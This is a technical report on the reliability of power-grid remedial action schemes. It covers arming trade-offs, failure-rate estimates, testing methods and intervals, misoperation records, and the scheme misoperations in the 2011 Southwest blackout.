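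*Incorporating failures of System Protection Schemes into power system operation* (Calvo, Tindemans and Strbac, 2016) compares arming with holding back generation. In its simplified British grid, wind power flows south over two double circuits. The operator decides how much wind power to accept, how much of it to arm for tripping, and how many wind farms to spread the armed amount across. The aim is to minimize the total of generation costs, protection payments and expected blackout costs. Disconnecting customers costs £30,000 per megawatt, 30 times the payment for tripping a generator.

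In bad weather, when faults are more frequent, a perfectly dependable scheme was worth arming above about 4 GW of available wind power. Less dependable schemes were worth arming only above about 6.5 GW because of the cost of their failures. Above that level, even a scheme whose communication channels worked 80 per cent of the time saved money. The grid could use about 10 GW of wind power with a scheme, whereas wind power beyond 6.9 GW brought no further savings without one.

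Over-arming helps explain how such a poor scheme can be useful. Suppose the operator arms four wind farms and each channel works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All four farms trip in only 41 per cent of cases, but at least two trip in 97 per cent, so the scheme will usually work if two are enough.

More reliable equipment did not always reduce risk. With more than 9.75 GW of wind power available, the expected blackout cost was lower with the 80 per cent channels than with the more reliable ones, probably because an operator who trusts the equipment less chooses a more cautious combination of flows and armed generation. *Cost-benefit analysis of unreliable System Protection Scheme operation* (2015) similarly found that redundancy does not necessarily reduce the risk that operators run. An owner who adds a second channel and then raises exports may gain revenue instead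 of reducing risk. The British model leaves out inadvertent operation, voltage limits and instability, so it probably overstates the benefit of arming.

### Failure rates that nobody knows well

Panteli, Crossley and Fitch, in *Determining the reliability requirements of system integrity protection schemes*, suggest setting a target for the probability that a scheme fails on demand, as the process industry does for its safety systems. An owner would find it hard to show that a particular scheme meets such a target. NERC describes remedial action schemes as unique and customised, so the owner cannot pool records from hundreds of identical ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a scheme fails on less than 1 per cent of demands, the owner would need about 300 correct operations in a row. Surveys of past operations provide some evidence, but they mix many designs.

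Modellers therefore build their estimates from the failure rates of individual parts. Calvo and colleagues use 0.075 failures a year for a relay, 0.03 for a logic controller and 0.008 for a breaker, but their figures for communication channels are only illustrative. They assume that each fault stays hidden until the next inspection, so on average it lasts for half the interval between inspections. The chance that a part is broken at any given time is then roughly its failure rate multiplied by half that interval.

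With inspections every six months, the logic controller is out of action 0.75 per cent of the time. With inspections every six years, the longest interval that PRC-012-2 allows between functional tests of most schemes, the figure would be about 9 per cent. Modern controllers monitor themselves and report many faults immediately, so the true figure should be lower, by an amount that depends on the share of faults the monitoring misses.

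These uncertainties can change a decision. In the arming example with the once-a-century event, ten times as many false trips would raise the break-even cost from $6.05 million to $51.5 million. An engineer can still use such a model to compare two designs under the same assumptions or to see which part contributes most to the risk, but it is a weak basis for claiming that a scheme is safe enough to arm.

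## Laboratory and field tests of the complete scheme

An owner cannot learn from average failure rates that a technician has connected a trip wire to the wrong terminal. Someone has to feed signals into the finished scheme and check what comes out. Engineers can do this several times before a scheme goes live, first in a factory and then at the substations, with more real equipment at each stage:

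| Test | Real | Simulated | Faults it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance | Controllers, program, settings | Sensors, channels, breakers, network | Wrong logic, slow processing |
| Closed-loop simulation | Controllers or relays | The network and its response to each trip | Errors during fast transients or closely spaced events |
| Site acceptance | Installed equipment, wiring, power supply | Faults and power flows | Crossed wires, wrong scaling, dead channels |
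| End-to-end injection | The chain from relays to trip circuits at every site | Currents and voltages during the fault | Excess delay, settings that differ between sites |
| Monitored operation | Everything except the final trip | Nothing | False signals and arming errors in daily service |

Owners can combine or skip stages.

### From the factory to live operation

In a factory acceptance test, engineers compare the controller's outputs with a truth table, which lists the correct action for each combination of inputs. The four-unit plant has three bands of export (below 700 MW, 700 to 933 MW, and above 933 MW), and each of its two lines can be open or closed, which makes 12 combinations. Each unit can also be running or shut down, so the full table has up to 192 rows, though some are impossible. When both lines are open, the plant has no path to the grid and tripping two units does not help,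 so the designers have to decide what the scheme should do.

Engineers also test values on either side of each threshold, such as 699 and 701 MW. They ran a test of this kind, with 130 cases, on a replica of the Jim Bridger controller. The method's weakness is that the expected answers usually come from the same planning study as the settings. If that study gives the wrong arming level, the test will not catch the error, because the controller will still match the truth table.

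A closed-loop test replaces the fixed inputs with a real-time simulator, a computer that calculates the network's voltages and currents as fast as they would really change. When the equipment sends a trip signal, the simulator opens the corresponding breaker in its model and calculates the result. Engineers can then see whether the scheme responds properly to a second fault while the network is still swinging from the first. According to Aminifar and colleagues, validating newer schemes that rely on wide-area measurements often requires such simulators. The network is still a model, so an error in how it represents a generator carries over into the test.

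At site acceptance, technicians check the installed scheme point by point. They operate a breaker contact and confirm that the right input changes at the controller, then send each output and confirm that it reaches the right trip circuit. If technicians at the four-unit plant accidentally swap the trip wires for units 1 and 2, a test that trips both units will still pass. The mistake will appear only when the scheme sends a trip signal to one unit and the other shuts down.

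In end-to-end injection, crews at several substations connect test sets to the relays and use satellite clocks to start the same simulated fault at the same moment. They can then measure the delay from the fault to the trip signal across the real communication channels. Clock accuracy matters most for a scheme that compares voltage angles between sites, because at 60 cycles per second a timing error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 21.6 degrees. Southern California Edison's *PETS, Final Report* describes a project to put a portable real-time simulator at each substation connected to the line under test. The utility intended the project for line protection, but a remedial action scheme with sensors at both ends of a line needs the same coordination.

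Some owners may then let the scheme run on live measurements with its trip outputs disconnected. Such a trial can expose a noisy channel or an arming level that flickers on and off, but it may reveal little about how the scheme would respond to a real event. If the triggering event occurs once in ten years, a three-month trial has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including one. The trial is also expensive for the four-unit plant, which has to stay at 700 MW until the scheme can trip its units.

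A monitored period would be more informative at Jim Bridger, where Miller and colleagues report an average of 0.8 faults a week on the transmission system, or about ten in three months. The scheme also displays the action it would take for every contingency, so engineers could compare those actions with the planners' expectations without waiting for a fault.

### The Jim Bridger tests

The most detailed published results from Jim Bridger concern one part of the scheme, a relay that classifies faults. *Design and Testing of a System to Classify Faults* (Baskin, Thompson and Lawhead, 2009) explains that the scheme trips more generation for a short circuit across all three conductors than for one across two, and more for a fault close to the plant than for a distant one. A fault counts as severe if it lies within the first quarter of the line. The line relays have only two cycles to start tripping,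 so the classifying relay must be almost as fast.

The first design failed on the simulator. It checked for negative-sequence current, which appears when the three conductors carry unequal currents. In theory, a fault across all three produces none, so its absence should identify a three-phase fault. But the relay calculates its readings from a moving window of samples about one cycle long, and just after a fault that window contains both normal and fault current. In one simulated three-phase fault near the plant, this mixture made the currents look unequal for nine-eighths of a cycle. The relay would have had to wait too long or risk mistaking the most dangerous type of fault for a milder one.

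The engineers then wrote a new rule that requires a higher proportion of negative-sequence current when the total current is high. For the same simulated fault, the new rule produced the right result after half a cycle. Programs that calculate steady fault currents could not have revealed the original problem, because it existed only while the relay's readings were changing.

To test the new design, the engineers combined:

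- five patterns of power flow
- eleven fault locations
- ten fault types
- three points in the voltage cycle at which the fault began

This gave 1,650 simulated faults for each line. A full run took about 14 hours, or roughly 30 seconds per fault, and the engineers repeated it with different settings. Their final results for two of the lines were:

| Line from Jim Bridger | Two-conductor fault classed as three-phase | Distant fault classed as severe | Total errors |
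|---|---|---|---|
| Threemile Knoll | 1 | 43 | 44 (2.7%) |
| Borah (the worst result) | 5 | 94 | 99 (6.0%) |

All these errors could make the scheme trip too much generation but not too little, and Baskin and colleagues considered them acceptable. On the Threemile Knoll line, all 43 distance errors came from faults 30 per cent of the way along, just beyond the boundary for severe faults. The relay got the distance wrong for 29 per cent of the faults at that point and for none at 35 per cent. A test with faults only at the start, middle and end of the line would have missed the problem. The error rate may be higher between 25 and 30 per cent, where the engineers placed no faults.

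The simulator could not hold the whole western grid, so the engineers modelled the plant and its 345-kilovolt lines and used simplified sources for everything else. They checked this model by comparing its fault currents with those of the full grid model. The tests used a real relay but did not include the sensors on the lines or the controller that selects which unit to trip.

Engineers tested the controllers separately with a purpose-built simulator, both at the factory and on site. An operator can set every input by hand, or the simulator can replay a recorded or invented event and adjust the inputs when the scheme trips a unit. Before replaying a real event, the simulator removes the original scheme's response from the recording. Miller and colleagues report an input-to-output time of less than 17 milliseconds, against a limit of 20, but do not say how many cases the engineers ran.

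For redundancy, the scheme consists of two complete systems, C and D, either of which can trip a unit. Testing them together showed that they quite often selected different actions, mainly because their power meters were scaled slightly differently. Testing either system alone would not have revealed this problem. Near a threshold, C might select one 530 MW unit and D another, and a single fault would then shut down both. A separate supervisory unit therefore compares the planned actions and, if they differ, lets only one system act. The comparison takes about 12 milliseconds, so after a first trip the scheme holds any further event for 16 milliseconds to give the supervisory unit time to finish.

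### Southern California Edison's centralised scheme

Southern California Edison has moved some of its schemes onto shared controllers. Arons (2007) presented the early trial in *Piloting a Centralized Remedial Action Scheme (C-RAS) with Emerging Telecomm/Protection Technologies*. Zhang and Rodriguez describe four centralised applications alongside 12 stand-alone schemes in *How SCE is Revolutionizing Grid Stability with Centralized Remedial Action Schemes (CRAS)*.

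Relays at the substations send line status and power flows to controllers at the main and backup control centres. The controllers calculate the arming levels and send trip commands back to other relays. Two parallel systems, A and B, have three processors each, and a relay trips only if at least two processors in the same system command it. The controllers also check that the generation or load has tripped.

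Centralising the logic makes it easier to change, but a bad change could affect several schemes at once, so it helps to try new logic on a separate copy first. GE said it would supply Edison with development and test systems as well as the live one (ElectricNet, 2013). Zhang and Rodriguez say that automated procedures reduce the labour of testing.

The communication network needs testing under load more than any other part of the scheme. Edison's first version used GOOSE, a protocol designed for messages inside a substation, in which every device on the network receives every message. During a grid disturbance, many relays send and repeat messages at once, which could flood a wide-area network. Edison's engineers avoided this by customising virtual networks, but these became more complicated with each new scheme. In 2023 the company finished moving to a version of the protocol that addresses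 messages to particular devices. Testing one relay under normal conditions would not reproduce such a flood, so a realistic test has to make many relays send simultaneously.

Some of the generators that Edison's schemes trip belong to other companies. Cybersecurity rules prevent Edison from installing its networked relays at sites outside its territory, so its relay sends the trip command over a dedicated circuit to another relay at the generator. A test that stops at Edison's relay does not check that circuit.

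Despite its size, the Edison programme offers less evidence than the tests of one Jim Bridger relay. Zhang and Rodriguez, who work for Edison, do not give the number of test cases, the measured response times or any defects found. They call for thorough verification of the 2023 upgrade but do not describe how Edison verified it. The company may well have detailed records, but published figures are hard to find.

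### R8 and testing in segments

R8 requires a functional test every six full calendar years, or every twelve for a limited impact scheme. The test must show that the scheme, using the settings and logic in service, detects the right conditions and takes the right action on time. It covers every input the scheme uses for detection, arming, operation or data collection.

R8 mainly covers controllers and how the parts work together. A separate standard, PRC-005, covers the maintenance of ordinary relays and batteries. NERC gives the example of a relay that sends a power reading to a controller. For R8, the owner checks that the controller receives the reading, processes it and produces the right output, but not that the relay measures power accurately.

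Accuracy still matters because sensors drift. TCIPG's *In-Field RAS Testing*, from a university project with Edison and the French grid operator RTE, points out that owners calibrate schemes when they first install them but may need them ten or more years later. If the export meter at the four-unit plant drifts until it reads 5 per cent low, the scheme will arm at a true flow of about 737 MW instead of 700. The scheme could still pass the R8 test, so the owner depends on routine maintenance to find the error.

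NERC lets owners test the chain in segments, because testing it all at once would be impractical for many schemes. Each segment has its own six- or twelve-year test interval. The segments should overlap. Suppose technicians at the four-unit plant first check the wiring as far as the controller's input terminals, and later test the logic by typing in values on a laptop. Neither test covers the circuit board that turns the voltage at the terminals into a value in the program. If the second test starts with a real voltage at the terminals, it covers the board too.

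Segmented tests can also miss timing faults. Each segment may be fast enough by itself while the total is too slow, so the owner has to add up the measured delays and compare the sum with the deadline from the planning study. The tests may also be years apart, and a change made for one segment may affect another that passed earlier.

A correct operation during a real event also counts as a test, but only of the segments that operated. If the first line at the four-unit plant fails at full output and the scheme trips units 1 and 2, the owner can restart the test interval for that line's sensors and those two trip circuits. The sensors on the second line and the trip circuits for units 3 and 4 still need a test by their original deadlines.

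A real event is the only test in which the network itself responds, so it is valuable evidence if the owner has good records. Aminifar and colleagues describe how Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility in northern California, compares a scheme's event logs with synchronised measurements taken many times a second. Its engineers can then see whether the scheme acted as designed, acted late or failed to act. Because such events are rare, the company also monitors measurement quality continuously, so that it does not discover a gap in the data only after an event.

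If a segment fails its test, the owner has to tell the transmission operator at once, and the operator informs the reliability coordinator.

### The cost of waiting

NERC's drafting team acknowledged that the new six- and twelve-year testing intervals are longer than those in some regions, where schemes were already tested on an "annual or bi-annual" basis ("bi-annual" presumably means every two years). It said the new intervals balance the resources that testing requires against the harm that undiscovered faults could do, and it accepted that a longer interval increases the risk. It considered twelve years acceptable for limited impact schemes because their malfunctions pose little danger to the wider network. NERC published no failure rates or testing costs to support the choice.

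The approximation that Calvo and colleagues use for single parts also shows how much the interval can matter for a whole scheme. If λ is the rate at which hidden faults arise and T the time between tests, the scheme is out of action for about λT/2 of the time. With an assumed rate of 0.02 hidden faults a year, or one every 50 years, the results are:

| Time between tests | Average share of time out of action | Chance of a hidden fault just before the next test |
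|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 2% |
| 2 years | 2% | 4% |
| 6 years | 6% | 11% |
| 12 years | 12% | 21% |

The approximation slightly overstates the risk at long intervals, and the exact average for twelve years is about 11 per cent. If the event that triggers the scheme happens once in ten years, it would occur while the scheme is broken about once in 1,000 years with yearly tests, about once in 170 years with tests every six years, and about once in 80 years with tests every twelve years.

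Whether more frequent testing is worthwhile depends on its price. Let a be the number of triggering events a year, L the damage when the scheme fails to act and K the full cost of one test. The yearly cost of failures and tests together is aLλT/2 + K/T, which is lowest when:

T = √(2K / (aλL))

In an invented example, a scheme's failure to act causes $10 million of damage and the triggering event happens once in ten years. Testing every six years is then the cheapest choice only if each test costs about $360,000. If a test costs $40,000, the best interval is two years. The six-year limit in R8 therefore makes economic sense mainly where tests are expensive, hidden faults are rare or a failure does limited damage. An owner for whom none of these is true has good reason to test more often.

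Self-monitoring lowers the risk. If alarms immediately reveal 80 per cent of the faults, the hidden rate falls to 0.004 a year and the six-year figure drops from 6 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Redundancy also helps. Suppose either of two independent systems can do the whole job, and each develops 0.02 hidden faults a year. If the owner tests both on the same day every six years, both will be broken about 0.48 per cent of the time. Testing them alternately, one every three years, lowers that to 0.30 per cent with the same number of tests. A limited impact scheme may have no second system, so the full 12 per cent could apply to it.

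### When a test trips the plant

Testing is risky because a technician has to imitate the conditions that make the scheme act. WECC warns that disconnecting a wire or opening a test switch on a breaker's status signal can trigger a scheme that relies on that signal. If a technician at the four-unit plant did this while the plant was exporting 1,000 MW, the controller would receive a signal that a line had opened and would trip two units, removing 500 MW from a healthy network. Taking a current-sensing relay out of service can have the same effect, since zero current is also a sign of an open line.

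Test switches reduce this risk by letting technicians isolate part of the scheme without removing any wires. To do this safely, technicians block the trip outputs, confirm that they are blocked and only then change the inputs. WECC recommends permanent switches wherever the scheme detects events, processes logic, communicates or acts. It also asks for short, precise labels, the same names at every site and a written procedure. At Jim Bridger, the test simulator plugs into the switches of one system while the other system remains in service. The system under test then receives no signals from the real network.

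Blocking the outputs leaves the breakers untested, so technicians have to test them separately. They can move customers to another circuit before opening the breaker that would normally disconnect them. At a power plant, they can test a unit's breaker while the unit is shut down for maintenance. WECC suggests scheduling routine tests when power flows are low and the scheme would normally be unarmed. Technicians can then arm the scheme by hand and actually open the line, because the network can operate without the line when flows are low.

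A technician testing the line protection in a shared relay may accidentally set off the scheme. WECC therefore asks for clear labels on the relay and for procedures that alert the dispatcher before anyone tests it, changes it or takes it out of service.

Technicians may also forget to close a test switch after a test, which leaves the scheme unable to trip its units even though the test report records a pass. If this happened in one test out of 200 and nobody noticed until the next test, it would add 0.5 percentage points to the share of time the scheme is out of action, however often the owner tested. WECC lists test switch positions among the signals a scheme should record, and an alarm on each switch would let the dispatcher find the mistake the same day.

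## Surveys and counts of how schemes have performed

Real operations provide evidence that tests cannot. The most direct measure of reliability would be a count of how many times the network needed a scheme and how many of those times the scheme failed. Engineers have asked utilities for such figures since at least the 1980s, and regulators have required owners to record misoperations, but little of the collected data is public.

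### The international surveys

*Operational performance of bulk electricity system control aids* (Winter and LeReverend, 1989), a six-page paper in the journal of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, was an early attempt to assess how schemes had performed. A joint working group of CIGRE and the IEEE then carried out the survey that engineers still cite most, published as *Industry experience with special protection schemes* (Anderson and LeReverend, 1996). It covered the design, reliability, cost and operating experience of more than 100 schemes around the world. Anderson and LeReverend warned that a scheme that fails to detect its triggering condition, or detects it and does not act, can have very serious and costly consequences.

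In 2004 an IEEE committee on protective relaying began a new survey, which it sent out through the IEEE, CIGRE and EPRI, a research institute funded largely by American utilities. *Application Considerations in System Integrity Protection Schemes*, by Madani, Novosel, Begovic and colleagues, described the survey's structure while responses were still arriving. In the first part, utilities reported the purpose, type and operating experience of each scheme separately. In the second, they answered engineering questions once, according to the most common practice in their company. These questions covered redundancy, voting, arming, test procedures and frequency, and how a communication failure affects availability. *IEEE PSRC Report on Global Industry Experiences With System Integrity Protection Schemes*, by Madani, Novosel and colleagues (2010), summarised the results.

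The two-part structure saved respondents a lot of work, but it makes some comparisons unreliable. For example, a company might have ten schemes, eight with duplicate controllers and two without, and report in the second part that it duplicates controllers. If one of the two single-controller schemes then fails, an analyst who combines the two parts will wrongly record the failure as that of a scheme with duplicate controllers.

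The later survey also covered a wider range of equipment than NERC's definition does. Its list of 24 scheme types included generator tripping, load shedding by local frequency relays, power system stabilisers (which damp a generator's swings continuously) and gas turbine start-up. A failure rate averaged over all of these would be a poor guide to how often a scheme like the one at the four-unit plant fails.

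The reported failure rates are much harder to find than references to the surveys. *Mitigation and Prevention of Cascading Outages* (Vaiman, Hines and colleagues, 2013) cites the 1989 and 1996 papers and a 2001 CIGRE report as surveys of performance and reliability, but gives no rates from them. Any rate from the 1996 survey would describe schemes in service at least thirty years ago, many of them presumably built with older relays and channels.

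Even complete survey responses for 100 schemes would leave a wide margin of error. If each scheme were triggered once every ten years and its owner reported on the past ten years, the survey would cover about 100 events. If the schemes failed in five of them, the observed failure rate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 11 per cent. Dividing the 100 schemes among 24 types would leave about four schemes and four events per type.

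### Misoperation records in North America

NERC and the regional bodies have published counts of installed schemes, such as the total of 552, but there seems to be no public total for any year of how often those schemes operated or misoperated. Owners have long had to keep the underlying records. NERC and WECC's *NERC Petition for PRC-004-WECC-2 Retirement* (2018) explains that, under the standard then in force, owners analysed their schemes' operations, recorded every misoperation and supplied the documents to NERC or the regional body on request. Neither that standard nor PRC-012-2, which replaced it in 2021, requires anyone to publish totals.

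The west had a stricter rule for schemes on its major transmission paths. Operators had to review every operation within 24 hours, and protection engineers had to analyse it within 20 business days. If a scheme operated falsely, the owner had to take it out of service within 22 hours of identifying the misoperation, but a scheme that failed to act could stay in service if the owner repaired or replaced it within 20 days. In March 2018 NERC and WECC asked FERC to retire the rule because they considered it redundant. A public count that separated false operations from failures to act would be valuable, because a single misoperation rate doesn't show which is more common.

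Texas used the most detailed categories. Texas RE's *Regional Criteria For Analysis, Mitigation and Reporting of Transmission and Generation Protection* (2018) lists six kinds of misoperation by a remedial action scheme:

- failing to operate, or operating too late
- operating without the triggering condition
- causing an unintended adverse response in the network
- operating without solving the problem
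- failing to arm automatically when it should
- failing to reset automatically afterwards

Owners also had to give a cause, such as a wrong setting, a logic error, a communication failure or a mistake left uncorrected after maintenance. With enough reports, these categories could show whether owners should spend more on checking settings or on extra channels. But Texas RE keeps the reports confidential, which may make owners more candid, though it also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

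Far more data exist for ordinary line protection than for remedial action schemes, because relays of the same model protect many lines and respond to every short circuit on them. NERC collects misoperation reports for protection systems through a separate data request. These records can help an engineer estimate how often a relay inside a remedial action scheme will fail, but they don't show whether 700 MW is the right arming level or whether tripping two units is enough.

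The definitions also differ. Under the Texas criteria, a trip that workers cause during on-site maintenance does not count as a misoperation of ordinary protection. The definition of an unnecessary operation by a remedial action scheme has no such exception, so the same mistake with a test switch could be counted in the figures for remedial action schemes but not in those for ordinary protection.

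### What the counts leave out

Owners send an R5 analysis to the reliability coordinator only if it finds a deficiency, so the coordinator learns about failures but not how many times schemes worked. Six reported failures to act in a year would be a failure rate of 30 per cent if the schemes had been needed 20 times, but 1 per cent if they had been needed 600 times.

Dividing misoperations by the number of schemes instead would give a yearly rate per scheme, but the number of schemes is uncertain too. Ten misoperations a year in the west would be 5.2 per 100 schemes using the 2011 count and 3.5 using the 2016 count.

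Many faults are never counted. Henneberg and Erwin point out that R5 does not count a failure to arm unless the network needed the scheme while it was unarmed. If the triggering event happens on average once in ten years, the chance that it falls in a month when the scheme is wrongly unarmed is about 1 in 120, so about 119 of every 120 such month-long faults would go uncounted under R5. Texas RE's fifth category would have included all of them, provided someone noticed. The failure of one redundant system also goes uncounted if the other works, although engineers need that information to estimate how often both might fail together.

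Even a well-documented event can be hard to classify. Vaiman and colleagues describe a disturbance in Britain in 2008, when several generators tripped and frequency fell to about 48.8 Hz, against a normal 50. Relays disconnected 1.5 per cent of demand instead of the expected 6.5 per cent. The task force counts the event as a success because the frequency stopped falling and the operator restored supplies within 40 minutes. The relays were part of a distributed load shedding system, which NERC does not class as a remedial action scheme, but remedial action schemes can be just as hard to classify. A scheme that sheds less than a quarter of the planned load has not performed as designed, even if the network survives, so one survey respondent might report a correct operation and another a failure.

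### How much ten correct operations prove

Suppose a scheme has acted correctly all ten times the network needed it. Its observed failure rate is zero, but a fairly unreliable scheme could have the same record by luck. If the chance of failure on each occasion is p, and the occasions are independent, the chance of n correct operations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure probability still consistent with the record is the one that would produce it 5 per cent of the time:

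(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten operations this gives 26 per cent. A scheme with that failure rate would still work ten times in a row in about one case in 20.

| Correct operations without a failure | Highest failure probability at 95% confidence | Time needed if triggered once in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10 years |
| 3 | 63% | 30 years |
| 10 | 26% | 100 years |
| 59 | 5% | 590 years |
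| 299 | 1% | 2,990 years |

One failure in ten operations, rather than none, raises the upper limit on the failure probability from 26 to 39 per cent. To show that the probability is below 1 per cent, the owner needs 299 operations with no failures, or 473 with one.

Evidence accumulates faster for a scheme that faces faults more often. At 0.8 faults a week, the transmission system around Jim Bridger would have 299 faults in about seven years. Many of those faults probably require no generation to be tripped, so they mainly show that the scheme can correctly avoid tripping. The scheme's owners have also replaced it more than once. An earlier version's operations provide some evidence about the sensors and channels it shares with the current one, but much less about new logic.

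The formula assumes that operations are independent, which is often untrue. If a storm trips the same line ten times in an afternoon, the scheme may respond correctly ten times under almost the same power flow, which is closer to one trial than to ten. Failures can also repeat. The western rule on misoperations resulted from two disturbances in July 1996 in which the same piece of equipment misoperated twice within 24 hours.

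Inadvertent operation needs a different calculation, based on armed time, because it can happen whenever the scheme is armed. If false trips occur at random at a constant rate, T armed years without one give an upper limit on that rate of about 3/T a year at 95 per cent confidence. Ten years of continuous arming without a false trip are still consistent with a rate of 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. To show that false trips happen less than once in 20 years, the owner would need about 60 armed years without one. If the four-unit plant's scheme is armed for only 1,000 hours a year, ten calendar years contain little more than one armed year, so a clean record over that period would be weak evidence of a low false-trip rate.

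### Pooling the records of different schemes

No single scheme is likely to operate 299 times, but the records of many schemes can be combined. Thirty schemes with ten correct operations each would have 300 in total. If the events were independent and the owners reported all of them, these records would support the claim that the average failure probability across those operations is below 1 per cent.

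The average may hide a bad scheme. Suppose 29 of the 30 schemes never fail and the other fails 10 per cent of the time, ten times the target rate. That scheme still has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting through its ten operations without a failure, which would make the pooled record perfect. The problem is greater for remedial action schemes than for mass-produced relays because each scheme has its own logic, settings and network. A busy scheme can also dominate the total, for example by supplying 250 of the 300 operations.

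Self-reporting adds an error that a larger sample does not remove. Suppose schemes were needed 1,000 times and failed 50 times, a true failure rate of 5 per cent. If owners report 90 per cent of the successes but only half of the failures, the survey will contain 855 successes and 25 failures, a failure rate of 2.8 per cent. Self-reporting could also make the failure rate look too high. Engineers remember a failure that blacked out a town better than a correct operation that nobody noticed, and a utility with a troublesome scheme may have more reason to answer a survey about how others manage theirs. Without an audit of the respondents' logs, an analyst cannot tell which effect is larger.

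Pooled data are more useful for finding common causes. If a third of reported misoperations came from wrong settings, an owner would have good reason to check settings more carefully, even if the exact share were uncertain. A pooled rate can also serve as a starting estimate for a new scheme. If comparable schemes had failed once in 50 operations and the new one then worked correctly ten times, the combined estimate would be one failure in 60, with every operation weighted equally. The ten operations barely change the estimate, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the older schemes are comparable.

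Owners could get more evidence from the schemes they already have by recording events that do not require a trip. If flows at the four-unit plant cross 700 MW once a day, the scheme arms 299 times in about ten months. Comparing each arming with a separate measurement of the flow would expose a drifting meter or a mistyped arming level long before a line failed. However, most of these armings would happen under ordinary conditions, and they would not test the trip circuits or the choice of how many units to disconnect.

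## Misoperations in North American disturbances

Official accounts of single disturbances help explain how misoperations happen, which survey figures do not. Investigators work out what a scheme detected, what it did and what followed. In four accounts published between 2012 and 2026, a scheme either acted and caused harm or did not act when it was needed. Investigators did not trace any of the four problems to a broken part inside the scheme.

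### The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011

In 2011, an 11-minute disturbance cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California. The whole San Diego area lost power, in places for up to 12 hours. In their joint report, FERC and NERC (2012) reconstructed the sequence of more than 100 events using data from synchronised instruments that record the state of the network 30 times a second. They then reproduced the sequence in a simulation and used it to find out what would have happened if particular schemes had acted differently.

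Power reached the area by three parallel routes. The southern route was a chain of 500-kilovolt lines from Arizona to San Diego, including the Hassayampa–North Gila line. The northern route, Path 44, consisted of five 230-kilovolt lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear station. The third route ran between them, through the lower-voltage networks of a federal power agency and the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility in the desert east of San Diego. IID's only major connection to San Diego's network was a 230-kilovolt line called the S Line.

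Two minutes before the disturbance, the major paths were all within their limits, with the Hassayampa–North Gila line at 78 per cent and Path 44 at 59 per cent. The weak point was a pair of transformers at IID's Coachella Valley substation, which were at 83 per cent of their normal rating. IID's contingency analysis software, which continually simulates possible outages, had found 44 minutes earlier that losing one transformer would load the other beyond its trip setting. The operator was not watching the display, which had no audible alarms.

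At the North Gila substation, a technician was isolating a capacitor bank. He wrote the completion time for step 6 on the line for step 8 and resumed at step 9, skipping the step that would have diverted the current. He then opened a switch, which drew an arc, and relays correctly tripped the Hassayampa–North Gila line at 15:27:39. The same line had tripped two months earlier without causing a blackout.

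This time the diverted power overloaded IID's transformers, and each one that tripped pushed more power onto Path 44. A separation scheme at San Onofre was set to cut San Diego off from the north if the current on that path stayed above 8,000 amps.

| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Hassayampa–North Gila line trips | 5,900 amps |
| 15:27:49 | A generator at La Rosita, Mexico, trips | 6,200 amps |
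| 15:28:16 | Both Coachella Valley transformers trip | 6,600 amps |
| 15:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer trips | Up to 7,800, settling at 7,200 amps |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Transformers at Gila, Yucca and Pilot Knob trip | 7,800 amps |
| 15:37:55 | IID's El Centro–Pilot Knob line trips | 8,400 amps |
| 15:37:58 | S Line scheme trips 432 MW of generation at La Rosita | 9,500 amps |
| 15:38:02 | S Line scheme trips the S Line | 8,700 amps |
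| 15:38:21 | San Onofre scheme separates San Diego | None |

### How the S Line scheme made the overload worse

The S Line scheme protects a transformer at IID's El Centro substation. When more than 269 MW flows north from San Diego's network into IID's, the scheme trips generators at La Rosita, which feed the substation at the southern end of the line. If the flow exceeds 289 MW, the scheme trips the S Line. On 8 September it did both, about four seconds apart.

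Tripping the generators presumably works when IID has other connections, because less power flows north through the S Line. But once the El Centro–Pilot Knob line had tripped, the southern part of IID's network was connected only through the S Line. The flow on that line depended on how much power IID's customers were using, regardless of its source. Tripping the generators could therefore do little to relieve the transformer, and the missing power had to arrive over Path 44. The current there rose by 1,100 amps, which at 230 kilovolts is about 440 MW, almost exactly the output of the lost generators.

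FERC and NERC simulated other versions of the scheme's response:

| Response of the S Line scheme | Current on Path 44 afterwards | San Onofre scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Trips the generators, then the line (the actual response) | 8,700 amps | Operates |
| Trips the line only | 7,730 amps | Might not operate |
| Trips the generators only | Above 8,000 amps | Operates |
| Does nothing | Above 8,000 amps | Operates |

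If the scheme had tripped only the line, IID's network would still have collapsed, but San Diego and the area around Yuma, Arizona, would probably have kept power. Tripping the line helped San Diego, but not enough to offset the harm from tripping generation.

Less than a second after the El Centro–Pilot Knob line tripped, another scheme, Blythe Energy's, shut down a 128 MW gas turbine to protect a line in Southern California Edison's network. The turbine was not south of Path 44, so losing it did not add to the load on that path.

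### How the San Onofre scheme completed the blackout

The current stayed above 8,000 amps for 26 seconds before the San Onofre scheme, operating for the first time, opened the connection. This left San Diego, Baja California and Yuma as an electrical island with far too little generation. Relays began disconnecting customers within a second as the frequency fell, but generators were tripping too. In Baja California, the relays shed 512 MW of load while the area lost about 590 MW of generation, which left it more dependent on San Diego than before. The Mexican utility, CFE, said it had designed its load shedding for a larger island in the southern part of the western grid. The smaller island collapsed 17 seconds after the separation. Both San Onofre reactors also shut down, although they were still connected to the northern side.

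Edison owned the separation scheme and classed it as a safety net. Neither Edison nor any other affected company had studied how its operation would affect the network. A safety net sacrifices service in one area to protect the rest, and most of the western grid did stay in service that day, so a study might have supported keeping the scheme. But it would also have shown that 8,000 amps, or about 3,100 MW, was a limit the operators had to respect.

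Nobody was monitoring that limit. The California grid operator, CAISO, was watching the path's 2,500 MW rating and believed it had 30 minutes to bring the flow back below it. It ordered several small generators to start, but none could do so in time. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have shed about 240 MW of load in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. By a rough calculation, that would have cut the current by about 600 amps, from the final 8,700 to roughly 8,100, still slightly above the limit. Operators would have had to start early enough to shed more.

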